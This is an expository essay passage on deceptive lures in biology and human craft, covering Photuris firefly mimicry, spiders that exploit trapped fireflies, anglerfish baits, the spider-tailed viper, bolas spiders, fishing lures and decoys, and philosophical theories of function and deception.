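Most males that a *Photuris* female answers escape. In *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males*, Maquitico, Coronado and colleagues (2024) cite Lloyd's capture rates for *P. versicolor* hunting two *Photinus* and two other *Photuris* species. The rates were 4%, 9%, 20% and 54%, and Lloyd did not explain why they differed so much. Lloyd also saw a female of a different *Photuris* species answer 25 males before she caught one.

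Maquitico and colleagues measured hunting success in a pine and oak forest in central Mexico, where *Photuris lugubris* females hunt *Photinus palaciosi* males. They watched hunting females on 92 occasions, for a total of 56.8 hours, and saw nine captures, a success rate of 9.8% per occasion. The rate per male must be lower, since each female generally attracted several males. The researchers did not mark the females, so they probably counted some on more than one night.

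Females that exchanged flashes with males more often drew more males within 5 centimetres, about the distance from which females usually attack. But the number of males that came this close had no detectable effect on whether a female caught one. In this species, false answers seem to be much more effective at attracting males than at helping females catch them.

Males of some firefly species get flash answers from more predators than potential mates. El-Hani and colleagues describe a study in which Lloyd followed 199 males of one *Photinus* species for a total of 10.9 miles while they gave 7,988 flash patterns. Two females of their own species answered, as did eleven predatory *Photuris* females.

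The bird's decision about wasps and flies in the previous section helps to explain why males approach answering lights at all. Suppose that a tenth of the males answered by *Photuris* die, and that every answer from a female of the right species leads to mating. Of the thirteen answers, the two from the right species would lead to mating, and the eleven false ones would kill about one male. A male that ignored all thirteen would be safer but would have no offspring, and an answering flash is still his best evidence that a mate is nearby. The estimate is rough, because it combines figures from different species and ignores competition between males. At the highest of Lloyd's capture rates, the eleven false answers would kill about six males.

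### How a female's answers change

*Photuris* females also use flashes as honest signals to find mates. Buschman (2013), in *Courtship flash communication in two Photuris fireflies*, reared fireflies from eggs and filmed their exchanges in the laboratory, which were too fast to follow by eye. Males of one form of *P. versicolor* gave two to five pulses about 0.7 seconds apart. Virgin females of the same form answered with one to five pulses about 0.2 seconds apart.

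Mating changes which males a female answers. *Photuris lugubris Female Fireflies Hunt Males of the Synchronous Firefly Photinus palaciosi* (Maquitico, Vergara and colleagues, 2022) summarises a 1975 experiment in which Nelson and colleagues showed artificial flashes to *Photuris versicolor* females. Virgin females answered the pattern of their own males almost exclusively and ignored that of *Photinus macdermotti*, a prey species. Mated females did the reverse, and they held their bodies raised and their jaws open.

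The change affects luring more than appetite. Virgin *P. versicolor* females don't yet answer the flashes of *Photinus* males, but when Thomas Eisner, an entomologist at Cornell University, and colleagues offered them these males, the females quickly attacked and ate them.

In *P. lugubris*, courtship and hunting overlap. Maquitico and colleagues offered new males to fourteen mated females, and six of them mated again. In the field, they watched a female court a male of her own species while also answering passing *Photinus* males, with clearly different signals for each. During later fieldwork, they saw five males mate with hunting females, and one of the females dropped a half-eaten *Photinus* to mate.

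These observations bear on an old dispute about *Photuris* males, some of which use the flash patterns of prey species as well as their own. Lloyd proposed that they imitate prey to find hunting females and mate with them. Copeland objected that hunting females had already mated and no longer answered males in order to mate. Lloyd replied that fireflies confined in a laboratory do not behave normally. If hunting females of other species also mate again, as some *P. lugubris* do, Copeland's objection is much weaker, but that would not show that the males' imitation evolved as a way to find mates.

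### What selection has kept

A single *P. versicolor* female gives different answers to different males, so selection cannot have kept only one false flash. She might have inherited a separate answer for each prey species, or a general rule for timing her flashes to fit whatever pattern she sees.

In *Flash behavior of female Photuris versicolor fireflies*, Vencl, Blasko and Carlson (1994) presented simulated male flash patterns to females of known age, mating history and experience of flashes. Unmated females mostly answered their own species' pattern, after a delay that varied but averaged one second. After mating, they answered other species' patterns more often, and their delays in answering their own species' pattern changed.

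Vencl and colleagues found that females differed in their answers to a given pattern, with delays that varied from female to female and bore little relation to those of the firefly species living in the same area. If the females had inherited a list, they should all have given roughly the same answer, with a delay close to that of the prey's own females. The researchers concluded that the females' flashing becomes entrained, meaning it falls into step with any rhythmic pattern. A male would then see a light that kept time with his own, which might be enough to attract some males.

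This is hard to reconcile with the close matches Lloyd recorded in 1965. The species may differ, since Lloyd's females were unidentified and came from three states. Laboratory conditions may also have made the females' answers less accurate, as Lloyd argued in his dispute with Copeland. Testing females with an unfamiliar rhythm would help show whether they use a fixed list or entrain, because only females that entrain should answer it.

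Selection may favour only a rough match. Maquitico and colleagues point out that how accurately females imitate should depend on how selective the prey males are. If the males approach only a narrow range of answering flashes, selection favours females that copy those flashes closely. But if they approach almost any answering light, a *Photuris* female could attract them with the same flash she uses in her own courtship. Selection would then have favoured answering and attacking males of other species, without changing the flash. The *P. lugubris* female that used different signals for prey and for males of her own species is evidence against this for her species, but the researchers had not yet compared her signals with those of *Photinus* females.

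Lloyd suggested two ways the behaviour might have begun. *Photuris* females may first have caught males of other species whose courtship code happened to resemble their own. Alternatively, the false answers may have developed from the flashes females give when they walk, land or take off, which resemble some of their answers to males. Either way, the first males deceived could have approached a flash that had not evolved to attract them, and selection could then have favoured females that gave it more often or timed it better.

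If females inherit a general rule, one could deceive a male of a species her ancestors never met, with a delay no earlier female had used. Selection could not have favoured that particular flash, but it would have kept the rule because enough of the flashes it produced had brought males within reach of earlier females.

*Photuris* females adjust their behavior in ways that can look cunning. When a hesitant male starts to leave, a female may change the delay, length or brightness of her flashes. As a male approaches, she may move down the stem to a more hidden position and answer less often and more dimly. According to *Time*, Lloyd thought the range of imitation pointed to a more complex brain than entomologists had suspected.

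A complex brain does not imply an intention to deceive. In the experiments, the light a female saw and whether she had mated were enough to change her response. A rule linking these two factors to a flash does not need to represent what the male believes. The same is true of her finer adjustments, if an approaching light makes her flash more dimly and a receding one makes her change her timing. The results do not rule out intentions, but they can be explained without them.

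### A defence taken from the prey

The captured male gives the female a large meal, nearly two-thirds her size, and a chemical defence. Discover's *Femmes Fatales Fireflies* (1997) describes how Eisner's team discovered this defence. Many fireflies contain bitter, toxic steroids that Eisner named lucibufagins, from the Latin for "light" and "toad", because some toads have similar toxins. A disturbed firefly releases drops of blood, and a predator that tastes them quickly lets go.

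Eisner's team tested every firefly species they could get. *Photinus* fireflies always had lucibufagins in their blood. Adult *Photuris* females had them too, but females that had just emerged from the pupa did not, which suggested that the females got the toxins by eating *Photinus*.

The team then offered *Photuris* females to jumping spiders. The spiders ate females that had never eaten a *Photinus*, but immediately dropped those that had eaten one and those that the researchers had fed lucibufagins directly. A female that has just eaten a *Photinus* could differ from a hungry one in other ways, such as being stronger, but these steroids alone had the same effect as the whole meal, so they can account for the protection.

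Females also pass the protection on to their offspring. González, Hare and Eisner (1999), in *Chemical egg defense in Photuris firefly "femmes fatales"*, put lucibufagin on edible insect eggs and found that it deterred all three predators they tested. *Photuris* females also give their eggs a betaine, which they do not have to get from prey. The betaine deterred only two of the three predators, an ant and a ladybird larva. Both compounds reduced attacks on eggs in the field.

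Eating one *Photinus* is enough to protect a female from spiders for the rest of her life, according to Discover, but females keep eating them. In a laboratory experiment by Lewis and colleagues, one female ate eight of the eleven *Photinus* males offered to her over seven days. The later males must have had some other value, perhaps as food or as a source of more steroid for her eggs.

*Photuris* females also get this prey without luring it. They attack flashing fireflies in the air, and *Thieves in the Night* (Faust, De Cock and Lewis, 2012) reports that they steal *Photinus* that spiders have already caught and wrapped. A stolen firefly contains the same steroid toxins as a lured one, so the value of those toxins alone doesn't explain why females imitate their prey's mates. The imitation must also bring females prey they would not otherwise catch, or let them catch it with less effort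 or risk.

### How males reduce the risk

Males of *P. palaciosi* are slow to approach a *Photuris* female. Maquitico and colleagues saw them stay in the air less than a metre away, exchanging flashes for several minutes without coming nearer, whereas they fly directly to females of their own species. When the *Photuris* female moved towards them, they often dropped several centimetres, and she did not follow. All nine captures came on a female's first attack of the night, although some females attacked up to six times. The comparison with normal courtship is weaker evidence than the capture counts because it rests on the researchers' general experience of the species.

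*P. macdermotti* males fly towards an answering light but usually land a few centimetres short of it. They walk the rest of the way, flashing at longer, irregular intervals. This gives other males time to arrive, and the rivals then deceive one another. Some answer other males with imitation female flashes. Others add an extra flash to a rival's pattern, and females usually do not answer the altered pattern.

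*Photuris* females sometimes add an extra flash at the same point in the pattern as the males they hunt. El-Hani and colleagues report Lloyd's interpretation that each side imitates the other. A male's extra flash may make his rivals suspect a predator and give up. A predator's extra flash may make males think a rival is already there, and so presumably a real female. Nobody knows which side began first.

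Selection probably acts more strongly on the males than on the predatory females, because a male that makes a mistake can lose his life, while a female that fails loses only a meal. Biologists call this the life–dinner principle, and it could explain why most males escape. But a wary male that hesitates in front of a real mate may lose her to a faster rival.

Males cannot make themselves less conspicuous to predators without losing mates. Live Science's *Firefly's Flash Can Bring Sex or Death* describes an experiment in which Sara Lewis and colleagues put out electronic imitation fireflies. Predatory *Photuris* were more attracted to the flashing ones than to identical ones that stayed dark, and frequent flashes attracted them most. Females of the prey species also prefer showy males.

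### Spiders that exploit trapped fireflies

Some spiders benefit from firefly courtship without producing any light. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Spiders manipulate and exploit bioluminescent signals of fireflies*, studied the orb-weaving spider *Araneus ventricosus* and the firefly *Abscondita terminalis* near Wuhan, China. The male firefly has two lanterns and attracts females with series of pulses. The female stays in one place and gives single pulses from one lantern. Males caught in a web with a spider on it flashed like females, which attracted more males into the web.

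Male fireflies fly about more than females, so they are more likely to be caught in a web, according to Mongabay's *Spiders turn male fireflies into female mimics to lure more prey*. Smithsonian magazine's *These spiders use captured fireflies as flashing lures to snare more prey* reports that webs caught more males when a spider was present, which suggested that the spider influences how trapped males flash. Dinesh Rao, a spider biologist who reviewed the paper for the journal, said it clearly showed that a trapped firefly attracts others, and called the idea that the spider manipulates the signal "very intriguing".

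The males that fly into the web make much the same error as a *Photinus* male that approaches a *Photuris* female. But here the sender is a trapped male that gains nothing from its flash, and the spider benefits. It is also unclear whether selection shaped the spider's behaviour for this effect. Spiders handle and bite many kinds of prey, and a bitten firefly might flash differently because it is injured, in which case the extra catch could be a side effect. Evidence that the spider treats fireflies differently from other prey, in ways that keep them flashing, would make selection for luring more likely.

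Another spider, the sheet web spider *Psechrus clavis*, may attract prey just by delaying its meal. Researchers at Tunghai University in Taiwan noticed that it left captured winter fireflies glowing in its web, so they put firefly-like LEDs in some webs and left others unlit. Live Science's *Spiders seen keeping fireflies as glowing prisoners that draw more prey* reports that the lit webs attracted three times as much prey. They attracted ten times as many fireflies, according to TerraDaily. The LEDs attracted prey with no spider handling them, so a spider doesn't have to alter the light for it to work as bait.

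## Anglerfish and other animals with lures

Anglerfish carry bait on their own heads, whereas a spider that leaves a firefly glowing in its web uses another animal's light. In *A total-evidence phylogenetic approach to understanding the evolution*, Maile, Smith and Davis (2025) trace one of the first accounts of anglerfish luring to Aristotle, who wrote about a "fishing-frog". They count 408 living species of anglerfish and their close relatives, including flat goosefishes on muddy seabeds, stocky frogfishes in shallow water, and the deep-sea anglerfishes.

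### The rod and the bait

The rod is the first spine of the dorsal fin. In most fishes this fin is on the back, but an anglerfish has the first spine on its snout, where muscles can swing it around. Biologists call the rod the illicium, from a Latin word that *Histocompatibility and Reproduction* translates as "to entice", and the lure at its tip the esca, Latin for "bait".

In most species the bait looks like a worm, a crustacean or a small fish, and the anglerfish moves it the way that animal moves, according to the Australian Museum's *Striate Anglerfish, Antennarius striatus (Shaw, 1794)*. The striate anglerfish is a frogfish whose bait has two to seven worm-like appendages. It holds the rod back against its head until it fishes, then swings it forward in front of its mouth.

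Some species lure prey with scent. Lynch (2026), in *Research traces evolution of anglerfishes’ famed fishing-rod lures*, reports that videos show batfishes pushing the bait out of their heads and releasing chemicals towards the sand, where clams and worms live. Frogfishes can release chemicals into a current and ambush the animals that follow the scent upstream.

Deep-sea anglerfish live below about 300 metres. Males are tiny and have no lure. In most species, the female's bait glows because it contains light-producing bacteria, which she collects from the surrounding water. Pietsch writes in *The Biology of Deep-Sea Anglerfishes* that the bait also contains light-absorbing pigment, reflecting tissue, tubes that guide the light, nerves, blood vessels and muscle fibres. Researchers don't know what most of these parts do.

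### From approach to capture

Biologists know the strike best from species that live in shallow water. *Lophiiformes (Anglerfishes)* describes how the anglerfish, often coloured like its surroundings, stays still until it senses prey, then starts to move its rod. When the prey is close enough, the anglerfish opens its mouth and rapidly expands the space inside, sucking in water and prey. David Grobecker and Theodore Pietsch showed with high-speed film in 1979 that frogfish can do this in less than 10 milliseconds. A stonefish takes 15 milliseconds and a European perch takes 40.

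Few fish survive a frogfish's attack to learn from it, just as few predators survive attacking a coral snake. Any wariness of the frogfish's bait therefore probably comes from narrow escapes or from natural selection.

Pietsch and Grobecker had described the most convincing bait a year earlier in *The Complete Angler* (1978), which Science Frontiers' *Fish Creates Fish* summarises. A frogfish from the Philippines, which looks like a rock or a shell, has a bait with fins, a tail and black spots for eyes. The bait resembles small fish from the same region. When the frogfish waves it, predatory fish come close enough for the frogfish to snap them up. Pietsch and Grobecker supposed that the bait evolved because it saves energy in getting food.

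The likeness is good evidence of imitation, since fins, a tail and eye spots are unlikely to appear together on a scrap of skin by chance. It is weaker evidence of what the victims respond to, because a hungry fish might come just as readily to a plain flap of skin moved in the same way. Offering fish both would test this.

The attack rule for birds and wasps also explains why a predatory fish might keep taking such risks. Here the model is a good meal and the mimic is deadly. If being eaten harms a fish as much as 1,000 small meals would benefit it, the fish does better on average by approaching, as long as no more than about one in 1,000 of these apparent small fish is a bait. Frogfish should therefore do best where they are rare compared with the fish their baits resemble.

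### How little anyone has seen in the deep sea

The exact function of a deep-sea anglerfish's light "has not been observed", according to *Diverse deep-sea anglerfishes share a genetically reduced luminous symbiont*, a 2019 study of the bacteria that produce the light. Many of these species have never been filmed or seen alive. Popular accounts nonetheless describe the fish drawing prey to its light as though people had watched it happen.

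The black seadevil, *Melanocetus johnsonii*, is one of the better-known anglerfish species. Albert Günther of the British Museum described it in 1864 from a single female, which had a fish nearly twice her length coiled in her belly. No one filmed a living one until November 2014, when researchers from the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute recorded a female about 580 metres down (MBARI, *Amazing “black seadevil” anglerfish observed in Monterey Bay*, 2014). In January 2025 a team in the Canary Islands saw another near the surface. Bittel (2025), in *Scientists capture extremely rare footage of a black seadevil*, calls the footage only the second recording of the species alive.

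A recording of a black seadevil feeding followed in late 2026. Cara (2026), in *Scientists Finally Know How This Deep-Sea Monster Eats*, describes how Eva Paulus and colleagues caught a live female on a research cruise in 2021 and quickly moved her to a shipboard aquarium of deep seawater at 4°C. The ship was off Namibia, according to Girotto (2026), in *Diabo Negro é filmado engolindo presa pela 1ª vez; veja*. When the researchers pushed a dead lanternfish against her mouth, she seized it by reflex. She thrust her upper jaw forward, dropped the lower one, and expanded the bones of her mouth to suck the fish in.

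This is good evidence about the last step of the strike, which looks much like a frogfish's, but not about the lure, because the researchers hand-fed her dead prey. Their filming lights had also probably blinded her. On underwater vehicles, lamps bright enough for filming may likewise stop the behaviour researchers want to record. After the 2014 encounter, the expedition's leader, Bruce Robison, still wanted to know whether the fish keeps its light on all the time or uses some pattern, National Geographic (2014) reported.

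The evidence that deep-sea anglerfish lure their prey is indirect but fairly strong. The glowing bait hangs in front of a huge mouth, on the same spine that shallow-water relatives use to catch fish, and their stomachs contain prey. Pietsch told Live Science that the light might also make the fish look big and frightening to predators, or disguise it as a stinging jellyfish.

### Light as a signal to mates

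Another possibility is that females use the light to attract males. Maile and Davis looked for evidence of this in the anglerfish family tree. Brown (2026), in *Inside the extremely bizarre sex lives of anglerfish*, reports that they combined observations of 118 museum specimens with DNA data. They mapped lure types onto the tree and used fossils to estimate when each type appeared.

| Lure | Group | Estimated origin |
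|---|---|---|
| Movement only | Common ancestor of living anglerfish | About 72 million years ago |
| Chemicals | Batfishes | About 49 million years ago |
| Light | Deep-sea anglerfish | 34–23 million years ago |
| Chemicals | Frogfishes | About 5 million years ago |

Anglerfish with glowing lures split into new species faster than other anglerfish. Maile and Davis point out that lanternfishes and other deep-sea fishes that signal to mates with light show the same pattern. If males approach only the right kind of light, populations whose lights differ will stop interbreeding and can become separate species. A female can also cover and uncover her light, which would help her signal.

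Glowing lures evolved only once in this group, at about the time its members moved into open deep water, so we can't tell whether the light or the new habitat caused the burst of new species. Pietsch also notes that taxonomists have mostly relied on differences in the bait to decide what counts as a new species. It is therefore partly circular to treat each deep-sea species' distinctive bait as a sign that lures do more than attract prey.

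If Maile and Davis are right, the light is an honest signal to males as well as a lure for prey, much as a *Photuris* female flashes both to mate and to hunt. Selection could have kept the light for both effects, which would make it harder to say that it exists *because* it misleads, at least until researchers know how much each effect contributed.

### Imitation and sensory exploitation

The frogfish's fish-shaped bait seems to imitate a particular kind of prey, but a glowing ball in the dark may not imitate anything specific. It could work because the animals it attracts already tended to approach lights or small moving things before the lure evolved. Biologists call this sensory exploitation.

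Experiments could test whether a lure mimics a particular model or exploits a general bias. If it depends on a particular model, changing its shape while keeping its brightness and movement the same should make it less effective, and animals with no interest in the model should ignore it. A lure that exploits a general bias should attract many kinds of animals and keep working after its shape is changed. Nobody has managed to run these experiments on anglerfish in the deep sea.

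It is less clear whether an animal that falls for sensory exploitation makes any error about what is there, and the answer largely depends on why it has the bias. If fish approach small lights in the deep sea because such lights usually come from something edible, a fish that swims up to an anglerfish's bait makes a receiver error by treating a place with a predator as a place with food. It need not mistake the bait for a shrimp or any other animal, so its error is less specific than the *Photinus* male's.

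Other biases have nothing to do with food. In 2024 Samuel Fabian and colleagues published motion-capture recordings showing that insects around lamps tilt their backs towards the light. This normally keeps an insect upright, because the sky is usually brighter than the ground, but near a lamp it can steer the insect in circles. A spider with a web beside the lamp benefits. The insect misjudges which way is up rather than expecting a meal or a mate.

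An animal that approaches something to find out what it is may not be making an error. A fish that inspects every unfamiliar light correctly treats the light as unfamiliar. If it is eaten, that doesn't show it was mistaken, because a fish that knows the risk and is hungry enough to take it can also be eaten.

Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, would exclude the plainest lures from deception for a different reason. They require a deceptive trait to be a partial copy of a model, so a light that copies nothing doesn't qualify. This requirement is harder to apply than it sounds, because a glowing bait could be a partial copy of one species of shrimp, of luminous prey in general, or just of "a light". The broader the model, the less imitating it differs from exploiting a bias.

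### The viper's false spider

The spider-tailed horned viper of western Iran has a swollen tail tip fringed with long scales that look like legs. When collectors brought the first specimen to Chicago in 1968, people at the Field Museum thought the tail was deformed, perhaps by a tumour. The specimen stayed on the shelf until a second snake with the same tail turned up in 2003, and scientists named the species in 2006, according to the museum's *A fake spider at the tip of this snake’s tail* (2026). Sara Ruane and Georgios Georgalis have since scanned the first specimen and found ordinary viper bones inside the tail. The "spider" is entirely on the outside, so a fossil skeleton would not show it.

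Behzad Fathinia and colleagues first tested the spider-tailed viper's lure in captivity. *The remarkable spider tailed viper* (2015) describes how they put sparrows and baby chickens into a young male's enclosure and recorded them on closed-circuit video. The birds approached and pecked at the tail, and the snake struck and bit them in less than half a second. The experiment showed that the tail could attract birds, but it used only one snake, and the birds could not leave.

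The team then watched undisturbed vipers in the wild for about two and a half years. The snakes lay hidden among rocks and wriggled their tails. When a bird pecked at the "spider", the strike took about 0.2 seconds (National Geographic, 2016). The adult vipers caught only migratory birds. Local birds may have learned about the snakes from narrow escapes, or selection may have made them wary, whereas migrants might never have met a spider-tailed viper before. The difference could also have a simpler cause, such as migrants being hungrier.

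The two studies show that the lure works on wild birds. No one has shown as much for a deep-sea anglerfish. It is still unclear from the studies whether the lure works because it looks like a spider, since chicks peck at many kinds of small moving things and many snakes lure prey with a plain tail. The leg-like scales suggest that the likeness matters, because it is hard to see why selection would otherwise have kept them. Artiga and Paternotte note that the tail wouldn't stand up to close inspection, but a rough likeness may be enough, since a bird close enough to inspect the tail is already within the snake's range.

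The vipers wriggled their tails whether or not birds were around, so the behaviour doesn't depend on the snake noticing prey. Puff adders in South Africa are more selective. Researchers recorded nearly 5,000 hours of their hunting, and The Conversation's *New puff adder behaviour uncovered* reports that the snakes waved their tails and extended their tongues as lures, but used the tongue only when frogs were present. The snakes must therefore be able to tell frogs from other prey, even at night.

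### Bolas spiders and the scent of female moths

Bolas spiders provide the clearest evidence that a lure can depend on a particular model. An adult female of the genus *Mastophora* hunts at night by swinging a sticky drop on the end of a silk thread at passing moths. The thread is short, so she would catch very little if she relied on moths coming near by chance.

William Eberhard watched these spiders in Colombia and reported in 1977 that they caught only male moths, which approached from downwind. Male moths find mates by flying upwind towards the sex pheromone, a scent that females release. Eberhard concluded that the spider imitates that scent. Light or the smell of food would probably have attracted female moths as well.

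This was still an inference from the moths' behaviour until Mark Stowe, James Tumlinson and Robert Heath tested it chemically in 1987. They collected the air around hunting females of *Mastophora cornigera* and found three compounds that are common in the sex pheromones of female moths. Certain orchids attract male insects in a similar way.

Artiga and Paternotte doubt that anything like identification happens in the moth's brain. The male may just fly upwind whenever the right molecules reach his antennae. But males have this response only because it led earlier males to females, so he still makes a receiver error when it leads him to a spider.

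Different moths use different pheromones, which is a problem for a spider that preys on more than one species. Kenneth Haynes, Kenneth Yeargan and colleagues studied *Mastophora hutchinsoni* in Kentucky, where most of its prey are bristly cutworm moths, which fly early in the night, and smoky tetanolita moths, which fly later. In 2000 the researchers reported that the spider's scent contained both components of the cutworm's pheromone, in about the same proportions as the female moth's. Two years later they reported that this scent interferes with the attraction of tetanolita males, and that the spider releases less of it as the night goes on. An internal clock would be enough to produce this change, so the spider doesn't have to know which moth is flying.

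## Fishing lures and decoys made by people

A fish that strikes at an angler's plastic minnow makes much the same error as one that swims up to a frogfish's fish-shaped bait, since both treat an inedible object as a small fish. Frogfish have their bait because it helped their ancestors eat and reproduce, whereas people make plastic minnows in order to catch fish.

A lure as a whole gets its function from a person's purpose, as a screwdriver does. This is less clearly true of the details of its shape and colour, because makers have often chosen these by trying different versions, without knowing why fish preferred one of them.

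### Who deceives the fish?

The traditional definition of deception requires both an intention to deceive and a false belief in the one deceived. A fishing lure has no intentions, so it cannot be the deceiver under this definition. If the fish's mistake can substitute for a false belief, the deceiver is the angler, who ties on the lure so that a fish will mistake it for food.

The maker of a lure is less clearly the deceiver than the angler who uses it. A tailor who makes a police uniform does not deceive the people whom its wearer fools. The maker may also have designed the lure for a different fish. The fishing magazine Bassmaster describes a lure that a retired engineer named Firmin designed for speckled trout in salt water, because that was where he tested it. The company that bought the design wanted to sell it for fresh water. When a freshwater fish takes this lure, the angler intended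 the fish's mistake, but Firmin, as designer, did not. But if a child drops a lure into a lake without knowing what it is for, the maker is a better candidate for the deceiver than the child.

In everyday language, people also tend to attribute the deception to whoever uses the decoy. Canadian Innovation Space's *Duck Decoy* describes the floating ducks that Cree and Ojibway hunters made from reeds and bulrushes, and calls deception the hunter's "most formidable weapon", which treats the decoy as only the means.

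Artiga and Paternotte's definition of deception applies to the thing that misleads, which must have the function of misinforming and must succeed in doing so. They allow functions to come from intentions as well as from natural selection. In their human example, Bill Clinton's denial of a sexual relationship had the function of producing a false belief because Clinton intended it to. A lure can therefore be deceptive without being a deceiver, just as a forged banknote can. The angler can still be said to deceive the fish, since that claim is about the person rather than the lure.

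Unlike a frogfish's bait, a fishing lure is not part of its user's body, but it still has a function for the angler. The galls on oak trees are a similar case in biology. Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, points out that galls result from selection on the genes of gall wasps, so they have a function for the wasp and none for the tree.

People can use decoys without meaning any harm. Conservationists set out painted decoys to attract seabirds to breeding colonies. The National Wildlife Federation's *Social Attraction Decoys* describes the return of puffins to Eastern Egg Rock in Maine as the first successful restoration of an island seabird colony that people had wiped out. A puffin that lands because it mistakes a decoy for another puffin makes the error the conservationists intended, and it may be better off for it. Neither the traditional definition nor Artiga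 and Paternotte's requires that the receiver be harmed, so both can count this as deception.

### What trial and error explains

Griffiths argues that a tool's shape can have a function that nobody intended. Suppose people try several shapes for a tool, and one works better because it is better balanced. They copy it more than the others until everyone uses it, but nobody notices that balance is the reason. Griffiths holds that the function of the shape is to balance the tool, because its effect on balance explains why tools now have that shape.

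The same can happen with a lure. Imagine a maker who carves twenty wooden minnows, all slightly different, and paints a red stripe on each, believing that red attracts fish. Fish ignore the stripe, but one minnow has a slight bend that makes it wobble in the water, and it catches far more fish than the rest. The maker hasn't noticed the bend, but copies that minnow as exactly as possible.

| Feature | Did the maker intend it to attract fish? | Did it lead to copies by attracting fish? |
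|---|---|---|
| The lure as a whole | Yes | Yes |
| The bend | No | Yes |
| The red stripe | Yes | No |
| Its rattle in the tackle box | No | No |

The maker's aim explains why the maker made wooden minnows at all, and why the maker copied the one that caught the most fish rather than the prettiest. It doesn't explain the bend, because with the same aim the maker would have copied a straight minnow if the fish had preferred one.

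A maker can copy a bend that makes a lure wobble without knowing what mistake the fish makes. Fish might strike because a wobbling fish is usually injured and easy to catch, or because they are driving off an intruder. In both cases they would be mistaking a piece of wood for an animal, and either mistake would be enough for makers to copy the bend. But if the fish were only inspecting the lure, the bend might catch them without misleading them.

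Philosophers disagree about the two middle rows of the table. If functions come only from intentions, attracting fish is a function of the stripe but not of the bend. Eaton argues in *Artifacts and Their Functions* that an artefact's function comes from a history like that of a biological trait, not from its maker's intentions. That would allow the bend to have this function, but a purely historical account has trouble with new inventions, such as the first plastic minnow, which was for catching fish before anyone had used it. Longy (2006) points out in *Function and Probability* that people credit most artefacts with a function as soon as they exist, before any cultural selection could have acted on them.

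Griffiths extends selection to cover such cases. Designers choose among alternatives in their heads and may judge them by a false theory. His example is an old racing car with a tapered tail that was supposed to reduce drag but never did. The red stripe's effect was likewise only imagined.

Artiga's *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* combines the two sources. In the clearest cases of function, someone in control of an object intends it to have an effect, and people have reproduced objects of that type because they had that effect. An object that meets only one of these conditions still has a function, but is a marginal case. This theory seems to fit lures best, because it explains why the whole minnow is a clearer case than the bend or the stripe while still allowing that both of those have functions.

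### Octopus lures and plastic worms

Pacific islanders have used the shells of cowries, a kind of sea snail, to catch octopuses for thousands of years. The University of Guam's *Octopus lures from the Marianas are the oldest in the world* reports that Michael Carson and Hsiao-chun Hung dated lures from Tinian and Saipan to about 1500 BC. Each lure was a cowrie shell tied to a stone sinker and a hook. The shells have holes and grooves where a cord could go. They were previously thought to be tools for scraping breadfruit or other plants, but they lack the serrated edge of known scrapers. Carson and Hung had no record of what the makers intended, so they inferred the shells' purpose from their shape and from similar lures found in Tonga.

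Emma Metcalf Beckley described the Hawaiian version in an 1883 account that appears in nupepa's *How Natives Once Fished* (2016). According to Beckley, an octopus would not come up for a shell that was ugly or had large spots. The best shells had very small red spots on a reddish-brown background, and fishermen called such a shell *ipo*, or "lover". They steamed less attractive shells over burning sugar-cane husks to give them the right colour. The octopus wrapped itself around the shell and held on while the fisherman pulled both to the surface.

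Tongans explain the octopus lure with a different story. Auckland Museum's *makafeke (octopus lures)* (2015) retells a legend in which an octopus carries a rat across the water to safety, and the rat then defecates on its head. In the legend, octopuses have wanted revenge ever since, so Tongans make the lure look like a rat. The body is limestone, the fur is a tiger cowrie shell, and the feet and tail are pandanus leaves and coconut fibre. People still catch octopuses with it. New Zealand Geographic's *Bait and switch* reports that people also made rat-like lures in Niue, Samoa and Fiji.

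Both lures contain a cowrie, which the University of Guam describes as a favourite food of octopuses. The simplest explanation is that the octopus is trying to eat the snail that normally lives in the shell. The Hawaiian name and the Tongan legend may never have been serious explanations of why the lures work, and Beckley reports that Hawaiian fishermen knew that an octopus in its hole looks out for food. But if Tongan makers did add the feet and tail to enrage the octopus, those parts may be like the red stripe, and it may be the shell that attracts the octopus. Fishing with and without the feet and tail would test this.

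The Hawaiian case differs from the bent minnow because the fishermen chose the red spots deliberately. Their choice explains why a particular lure had a red-spotted shell, but if they preferred red spots because such shells had caught more octopuses, trial and error explains that preference.

Fishermen can also be wrong about what works. Te Papa, New Zealand's national museum, describes pearl-shell lures from the Society Islands that resemble small fish and attract bonito, a relative of tuna. Fishermen owned large collections in different shades, often named them, and jealously guarded successful old ones. A US fisheries report from NOAA describes a belief among Pacific tuna fishermen that fine differences in shell colour have an important effect on the catch.

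A favourite lure may work better than others, but it also spends more time in the water. Suppose two identical lures each catch a fish on one trip in five. After an early success with one, their owner takes it on 90 trips and the other on only 10. The favourite will catch about 18 fish and the other about 2, so the favourite will look nine times better. People may then copy its colour, even though the colour made no difference.

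Modern makers have left clearer records of what they copied and what they found by experiment. According to the magazine *Game & Fish*, Nick and Cosma Creme shaped their 1949 plastic worm using a mould of a real night crawler, a large earthworm, but spent months cooking plastics, pigments and oils on the kitchen stove before they had a worm that felt soft and alive. Firmin would have an idea, make the lure, go fishing and, "if it works, I send it out". Sid Perkins reports in *Science News* that some companies now study fish behaviour and test prototypes of many sizes, shapes, materials and colours. This research should prevent mistakes like the one about the favourite lure, though a company can still learn which prototype catches the most fish before it learns why.

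Both fish and anglers shape commercial lures through their responses. Griffiths notes that an artefact's "fitness" is its tendency to be reproduced, which differs from how well it does its job. Manufacturers make more of the lures that anglers buy, so a colour can spread even if it appeals only to anglers.

A story about the first metal spoon lure sold to American anglers shows how a function might begin. According to The Fisherman's *Hooked On Artificials*, Joseph Buel was supposedly having lunch beside a Vermont lake in the mid-1800s when he dropped his spoon in the water and a fish seized it. He then began shaping kitchen spoons into lures. Even if the story is a legend, it shows the difference between receiver error and function. The fish presumably mistook the first spoon for prey, but the spoon was for eating and nobody had tried to deceive the fish. Buel made his later spoons to cause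 the same error.

### A decoy kept as an ornament

People have kept some decoys after they stopped hunting with them. Colonial Williamsburg has an iron duck that began as a weight for sink-box hunting, in which hunters shot ducks from a low floating hide. It now has the white body and yellow beak of an American Pekin, a domestic duck that no hunter would have been trying to attract. The museum suggests that someone turned it into a household object after governments ended most sink-box hunting.

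In *The use of decoys as a research tool for attracting wading birds* (2003), Crozier and Gawlik compared plastic flamingo ornaments, bags made of Tyvek (a synthetic sheet), and "Texas rags", which are knotted plastic sheets. The flamingos and bags attracted more wading birds than the rags or sites with no decoys. Crozier and Gawlik suggest that a rigid three-dimensional shape may matter more than detail. The type of decoy had a significant effect on white birds but not on dark ones. According to Conservation Evidence's *White wading birds preferentially land and feed in ponds*, the flamingos were white, so colour may also have mattered.

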